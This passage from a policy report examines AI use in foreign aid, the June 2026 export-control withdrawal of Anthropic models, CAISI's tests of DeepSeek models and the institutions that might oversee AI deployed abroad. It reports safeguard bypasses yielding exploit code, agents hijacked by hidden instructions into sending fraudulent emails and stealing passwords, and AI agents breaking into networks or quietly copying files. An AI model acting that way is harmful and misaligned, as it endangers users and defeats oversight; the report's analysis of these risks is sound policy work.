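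Local storage gives only partial protection against foreign access to data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, even from servers in France. Microsoft said it resisted unfounded requests, and such demands may be rare. Encrypting stored records with keys that only the ministry holds protects them better than a company's promise. But the clinics' assistant has to read a child's symptoms to respond to them, so ordinary encryption cannot protect that data while the model is processing it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, but the ministry still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

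### The nineteen-day withdrawal

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave foreign buyers their clearest example of what an American order can do. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter on 12 June that put both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

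The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned for a group of American organisations after the government approved them on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials on access for foreign partners, so a foreign company that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in its own network had to wait longer than an American one.

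Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every one it tried could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, which anyone could already download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although other researchers with the same prompts could check it. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

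Michael Aaron Cody concludes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. His argument is persuasive for Fable 5 but less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Restricting such a model could deny attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, at least until a rival model caught up.

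The direct harm to foreign users was probably small. Hardly any health ministry would have built its service on a three-day-old model, and the order did not apply to Anthropic's older models. But a similar order would work just as well on a model that thousands of clinics had used for years. Established services have stopped suddenly before. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under new European sanctions, and restored its email and other services only after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

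Foreign buyers still cannot tell when this might happen again. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. The administration has since written a framework for testing frontier models before release but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the framework's effect on sharing models with foreign governments is unclear, which is a problem for AI institutes that hope to test American models early. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Buyers should therefore assume that Washington is willing to use this power again.

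### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

American officials can answer that Chinese models are even riskier, and CAISI has evidence for this. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

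The best American model also solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, although the usual reason for choosing a Chinese model is that it is cheaper.

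Critics, including the software developer Eric Hartford, objected that the report treated weak safeguards as a national threat although CAISI had found no back door and no secret transfer of data to China. A model running on a ministry's own computers can work without sending anything to its maker. Another reason for caution about the report is that CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI. Neither point makes the hijacking result wrong, and a clinic would have a serious problem if its AI assistant obeyed instructions hidden in a referral letter.

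The tests don't show that Chinese origin is the cause. In *AfriGuard*, Meta's small Llama model was no safer in African languages than Alibaba's small Qwen model, so a model's size and its developer's effort on safety may matter more than the country it comes from. DeepSeek and the American laboratories have also released newer models since the tests. A ministry choosing a model in December 2026 would learn more from repeating the hijacking test on the models it is considering, with the filters it plans to use.

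### Open-weight models as a way out

An open-weight model largely removes the danger of withdrawal, because the ministry keeps the file whatever Washington or Beijing decides. The quality it gives up has become modest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In December 2024 the gap had been nearly ten months, by the reckoning of yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

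These figures may overstate open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Neither number is decisive for the clinics, because an assistant that is six months behind on mathematics may be just as good at treating malaria. Only testing it on local cases can show whether it is.

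Keeping the file is free, but using it can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If each takes half a byte in compressed form, then on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory

chips needed to hold the model = (2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5) ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 17.5

so the ministry would need at least 18, which cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices, before paying for electricity or engineers. A model with 70 billion parameters would fit on one. The ministry could also rent space for the large model from a cloud company. That company might cut it off too, but the ministry could then move the same model to another host and keep its test results.

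Would the threat of withdrawal justify switching? Suppose a closed assistant prevents 2,560 medical errors a year, and an open one that the clinics can afford prevents 2,000. These figures are invented. A nineteen-day interruption costs

2,560 × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ 133 errors

so even with one such interruption every year, the closed assistant prevents more errors. It would have to be unavailable for about 80 days a year before the open one did better. A sensible ministry would use the better assistant and keep a tested open model ready, much as a hospital keeps a generator. A defence ministry, which might lose its service exactly when it disagreed with Washington, could reasonably prefer the open model from the start.

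There are no good data on whether buyers have switched because of strict terms. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the new limits could help Chinese companies sell abroad, but that was a forecast. Nine months before the Anthropic order, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000 per cent since January 2025, so price and quality must explain most of that rise. A company that routes requests to many models could test the effect of strict terms by comparing its American and foreign customers. Both groups lost Fable 5 in June, but only the foreign customers learned that an order might single them out. If they moved to open models much faster than the American customers did afterwards, fear of exclusion would be the likely reason.

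American policy pushes foreign buyers both toward and away from Kimi, Moonshot's open model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves out open models, so its restrictions fall on the closed American models that the administration wants foreigners to buy. That makes Kimi more attractive. The chip rule has the opposite effect. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that nobody can recall published weights, but controls can still succeed at the right chokepoints, and computing power for training is one of them. If Moonshot's releases slow down as the company expects, Kimi will fall further behind, and foreign ministries will have more to lose when Washington withdraws a model.

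## Which bodies could do the work

In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Secretary cut off users around the world from Anthropic's two newest models. Yet no American official has a duty to find out whether an AI system is safe before the government promotes it or pays for it abroad. Other governments and international bodies could do some of this checking, but each lacks the authority, the engineers or the money.

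### Six tasks

The clinics' AI assistant would require six kinds of work. Governments have to negotiate, for example over which incidents call for a warning. Engineers have to test the model. Somebody has to assess the whole project, including its effects on nurses and patient records, and somebody has to attach conditions to the money or chips and enforce them. An office has to receive reports of wrong doses and break-ins. The health ministry also needs help to do more of this work itself.

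A negotiator must be able to commit her government, which an engineer at a testing institute can't do. A tester must be free to publish a bad result, which is awkward if his colleagues are selling the product. An assessor needs doctors who speak the patients' languages and the power to withhold funding. One body is unlikely to do all six tasks well, but if several bodies share them, warnings can get lost whenever work passes from one to another.

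### Who does what in Washington

| Task | Main American body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate with China | Treasury, with the US Trade Representative | Model testers, who work at Commerce |
| Test models | CAISI, part of Commerce | Power to require a test before export |
| Assess projects | State for grants; the public lenders for loans | A common safety test for AI |
| Attach and enforce conditions | Commerce for chips and models; lenders through their contracts | Conditions on whether the system works safely |
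| Receive incident reports from abroad | No publicly named office | A contact, a threshold and a deadline |
| Help recipients | State, since it absorbed USAID | The agency that wrote the AI playbook |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer presented the proposed alert system in New York after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). At the same appearance, they announced that a new Board of Trade would start work. Bessent can reach a senior Chinese official quickly because he already negotiates with He Lifeng about trade.

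Bessent is further from the technology. In May 2026 he said he knew nothing about approvals for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and that such decisions belonged to Commerce, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treasury has since become more involved, helping to write November's rule on rented chips, which Commerce enforces. It has also worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair software weaknesses that new models might find. That experience would be more useful if an AI agent attacked a bank than if it attacked a hospital.

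The State Department divides its AI work among several offices. In Fick (2023), the department's cyber ambassador described two of them, the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy and a separate envoy for emerging technology. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's 2025 reorganisation changed this structure and added a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which formally opened in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* lists its five offices, covering cyber security, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. The bureau reports to the under secretary for arms control and focuses on China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and terrorist groups.

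The older cyber bureau now has a more commercial role. In *Statement of Adam Cassady*, Cassady (2026) told senators considering his nomination as cyber ambassador that the bureau secures supply chains, promotes trusted technology and works on international standards. A Senate bill, S. 4570, would give it a programme to help foreign governments buy trusted American and allied technology. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a version that would let the programme support Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain partnership. Other officials on the economic side already run Pax Silica and negotiate over minerals.

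Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Brazil. The Bureau of Emerging Threats concentrates on adversaries, the cyber bureau promotes American technology, and Treasury's channel is with China. Each could reasonably expect another office to contact the Brazilian government. Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.'s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure* (2026) reports a similar worry from a former American cyber diplomat. Congress has also had trouble placing the work. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* (2025) includes the same study of verification for advanced AI twice, once under international security and once under economic affairs. The repetition may be a drafting error, but someone would still have to decide which side of the department does the study.

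### Promotion, control and testing in one department

The Commerce Department contains the International Trade Administration, which promotes AI exports; the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts them; and CAISI, which tests models. All three answer to the same secretary, who can stop officials from advertising a package that will never get an export licence and can send a model to CAISI without asking another department.

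The sales job could compromise the other two. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. A 1954 law opened the field to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety, and critics came to believe that the commission put promotion first. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. Commerce made a smaller change in 1987, when it moved export controls out of the International Trade Administration, but the secretary still oversees both.

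Nobody has shown that a Commerce Secretary suppressed a CAISI result to protect a sale. The current rules provide little opportunity to do so, because export packages don't need a CAISI test. The conflict of interest would become serious if Commerce adopted the otherwise sensible idea of testing every package, since a failed test would embarrass the officials promoting that package. A requirement to publish results by a fixed date would make interference harder.

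CAISI also has weak legal protection, and a later secretary could change its mission again. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The bill would make CAISI more permanent but leave it in the department that promotes the sale of American AI.

### The missing safety check

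A supplier could obtain American support for the clinics' assistant in several ways. The exports programme would check its ownership and cybersecurity. The Export-Import Bank would by law need a reasonable assurance of repayment. The Development Finance Corporation would look at environmental and social risks, which may or may not prompt questions about wrong doses. The State Department could award a grant that requires a safety test, but no current rule makes it include one.

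American agencies are more careful with AI they use themselves than with AI they help sell abroad. A White House memo of April 2025 required them to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. Its examples of such systems included medical tools. An American veterans' hospital would have to test an AI assistant before using it, but the government could help sell the same assistant to a Zambian clinic untested. The government could extend these requirements to AI it helps deploy abroad without a new theory of risk.

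It would need some staff. Suppose the government supports 100 medical AI projects a year, and two doctors each spend five minutes marking every one of 3,000 test cases per project. Then

marking time = 100 × 3,000 × 2 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours

or about 30 doctors working full time. Engineers, translators and visits to clinics would add to that. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a serious testing office could be smaller than many embassies. Most of the doctors should live in the recipient countries, where they would know the diseases and could later work for the regulator.

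### H.R. 7058

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act* (2026), or H.R. 7058, the State Department would assess how foreign adversaries use generative AI against the United States and its allies. The first assessment would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, followed by one more each year for three years. "Foreign adversary" means China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

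Each assessment would analyse the previous calendar year's incidents. Under the bill, these include propaganda and synthetic media, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and improvements to military or surveillance systems. The department would also have to describe trends, say how far it can attribute them to particular countries, and recommend responses. It would publish the unclassified part on its website and could classify an annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods.

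The reports could help negotiators by giving them a public list of incidents to discuss. But the bill covers only deliberate misuse by hostile governments, which is just one of the dangers. It would exclude the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, because no adversary sent them. It would also exclude a case in which an American-funded assistant gave children the wrong dose. The bill provides no money and doesn't say which State Department bureau should do the work.

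LegisLetter's *H.R. 7058* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 45 votes to none on 26 March. In June its sponsor, the Republican Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 7058 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the separate bill at the committee stage in August, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the text might still become law as part of that bill.

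The unanimous vote shows that both parties will support reports on what adversaries do with AI. A sponsor who wanted to cover assisted deployments could add to the assessment a list of the AI projects that the United States funded or promoted in the past year, with the tests each had passed and any harm people had reported.

### Too few people

Commerce and State may not have enough staff to take on new duties. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that officials warned of staff shortages at both departments during a congressional hearing in July 2026, although it quotes none of them on the point. The hearing also raised doubts about whether the two departments had clearly defined responsibilities for helping American companies abroad.

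Commerce's Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the AI exports programme overseas, has about 200 people and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. The 78 applications were about three times as many as officials had expected. David Fogel, the assistant secretary in charge, answered that the service's offices cover about 95 per cent of the world's output. Placing staff by economic output is reasonable for sales but poorly suited to overseeing assisted projects. Low-income countries together produce less than 1 per cent of global output, so the service could cover 95 per cent without an officer in any of them.

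The two departments also measure their results in a way that rewards sales. State told the hearing that it had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains since January 2025, and Commerce reported $428 billion in deals during 2025. Both can count the same deal if both helped with it, but an officer who persuades a ministry to delay an unsafe purchase adds nothing to either total.

Cuts have made the shortage worse. The State Department dismissed more than 1,300 of its employees in July 2025, the same month it took over what remained of USAID's work. Computer Weekly reports that the department has not disclosed the budget or staffing of its Bureau of Emerging Threats. David Small, of the security company Xcape, told the magazine that hiring cyber experts into the department was "like asking a career diplomat to debug a kernel panic" (a computer crash).

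*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) proposes that every State Department officer receive regular AI training and that promotion depend partly on AI skills. Training would help an officer in Lusaka ask a supplier which languages it had tested, but she would still need a specialist to run the tests. A shared team that any embassy, lender or aid office could consult would probably achieve more than placing one AI expert in each.

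### How Britain divides the work

Britain assigns AI testing and export promotion to separate ministries. The UK AI Security Institute, which does the testing and has over 100 technical staff, is part of the science and technology ministry, while the Department for Business and Trade promotes exports. The foreign ministry, the FCDO, has handled both diplomacy and aid since it merged with the aid ministry in 2020, five years before the United States made a similar change.

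Yet in Britain the business department both promotes exports and runs the unit that issues export licences, with advice from the foreign and defence ministries. This conflict of interest matters less than it does in Washington, because few countries depend on British chips or frontier models.

The British system has a different gap, because the institute concentrates on serious security risks. It is suited to testing whether the clinics' assistant could help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether the assistant gives the correct dose of a malaria drug. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, knows more about dosing and has run trials of how to regulate medical AI since 2024. The FCDO could pay the MHRA to help an African counterpart build test cases, and ask the institute to check whether an intruder could hijack the assistant.

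This arrangement would need a written agreement on who decides when the two advisers disagree. The FCDO should make the final decision on the grant because it controls the money, but it should have to publish its reasons for overruling either adviser. The FCDO will also need to protect the work from budget cuts, since Britain is reducing aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

### What existing international bodies could do

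A donor could also ask an international body for help. The table leaves out regional bodies and compares six global ones.

| Body | Mandate | Technical skill | Money for projects | Reach | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Standards, data and reviews of members | Policy and statistics | None | 38 members | United States only |
| World Bank | Loans, with binding conditions | Project assessment | Over $100 billion a year across the group | 189 members | Both |
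| Network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation on testing | The strongest in model testing | Members pay for their own work | 10 members | United States only |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific reports and discussion | 40 experts; no laboratory | None | All UN members | Both, but Washington voted against the panel |
| World Health Organization | Health standards and advice | Medical regulation | Limited | Almost worldwide | China; the United States left in January 2026 |
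| WAICO | Capacity building and matching buyers with suppliers | Untested | No published budget | At least 38 signatories | China only |

Only the World Bank lends large sums under binding contracts and has both rivals as members. But lending is its business, which puts staff under pressure to approve loans. An internal review in 1992 criticised a culture in which staff gained more from getting loans approved than from making projects work, and found that the share of unsatisfactory projects had risen from 15 to 37.5 per cent in a decade. The Bank created its Inspection Panel the following year. Staff would face the same pressure with AI projects, so someone outside the lending team should decide whether a test result is good enough.

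The Bank could start with a guidance note explaining how its existing health and safety standard applies to software, which would be quicker than negotiating a new standard. Police uses would be harder to address because the Bank's founding articles forbid it to interfere in a member's politics, and a government could argue that asking about surveillance of its opponents does that. Staff can reply that data in a health project must be used for health, a requirement that doesn't involve judging the government as a whole.

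The OECD could collect information about AI projects, because it already defines aid and compiles the figures. Every few years, two donors examine a third in a *peer review*. The reviewers could ask how many AI projects the donor changed or refused, and OECD statisticians could ask donors to record the supplier, model and tested languages of each AI project they fund. These steps would cost little and would begin the record that researchers lack, but they would not stop a bad project, because a donor can ignore an unfavourable review.

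Patients might also use the OECD's complaints system. Each government that has adopted the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies runs a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies' conduct. Zambian patients could complain to the American office about an American supplier. The office could offer mediation, which the supplier could decline, but it could not order compensation.

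An OECD recommendation on export credits asks public lenders to screen projects for environmental and social harm. It mainly covers larger loans repaid over at least two years, so cheap software could easily fall outside it. It also doesn't cover Chinese lenders, so stricter rules for OECD members alone might lead a ministry to borrow from a Chinese bank instead. Even so, many of the clinics' patients would be better off if the more careful lenders improved.

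### An atomic energy agency for AI

The most ambitious proposal is a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that projects to build superintelligence would eventually need a similar body with the power to inspect systems and require audits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month. A UN advisory body considered such an agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one yet. Some of the IAEA's jobs would suit AI much better than others.

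An AI agency could most easily copy the IAEA's help for poorer countries. The IAEA trains doctors and engineers and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment. Its safety standards are usually voluntary, but a state must follow them in any project the agency assists. An AI agency could adopt that rule unchanged. A ministry could buy whatever software it liked with its own money, but any AI assistant it set up with the agency's help would have to pass the agency's tests.

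Nuclear incident reporting rules could also be adapted for AI. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to warn the IAEA and any country that an accident may affect, and to give the time, the place and the likely course of events. A similar rule for AI would have entitled Australia to a warning about the Medicare case. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not give Australia that right.

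The nuclear convention has no numerical threshold for reporting, so an AI version could start with imperfect definitions. But a government that hides a reactor accident knows that its neighbours can measure the fallout, whereas an AI agent that quietly copies files may leave nothing for other countries to detect. An AI convention would therefore depend more on national laws that require companies to report.

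Keeping track of dangerous material would transfer only in part. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month. AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them in a similar way. Model weights are not. A compressed copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so on a connection of ten gigabits a second

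copying time = 1.4 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 1,100 seconds, or about 19 minutes

and the original stays where it was. An inspector who returned a month later would find nothing missing.

The IAEA also inspects mainly the wrong countries for this purpose. States without nuclear weapons accept checks on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. Most frontier AI laboratories are in two of those five, the United States and China. If an AI agency copied these rules, it could inspect a university in Nairobi thoroughly, but OpenAI or Moonshot only by invitation. To avoid this, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would put American and Chinese laboratories under inspection from the start, but it would also give both governments a veto.

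Enforcement has the same defect. When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its obligations, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The agency was also slow to acquire its present powers. It opened in 1957, but the treaty that generally required states without nuclear weapons to accept thorough inspections took effect only in 1970.

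Civil aviation offers a less intrusive model. Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators. Each country would license its own laboratories, and members would refuse to trade in AI products or chips with countries that failed the audit. The US government would not have to let foreign inspectors see a company's model weights, and a developer would lose customers if its government regulated carelessly.

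The plan could put strong pressure on a small exporter but much less on the United States or China, because few countries could do without their products. It also requires each country to have a regulator for auditors to examine. According to ABC Audio's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March not to create any new federal agency to regulate AI. Unless Congress gave the job to an existing body such as CAISI, the auditors would have no American licensing authority to examine.
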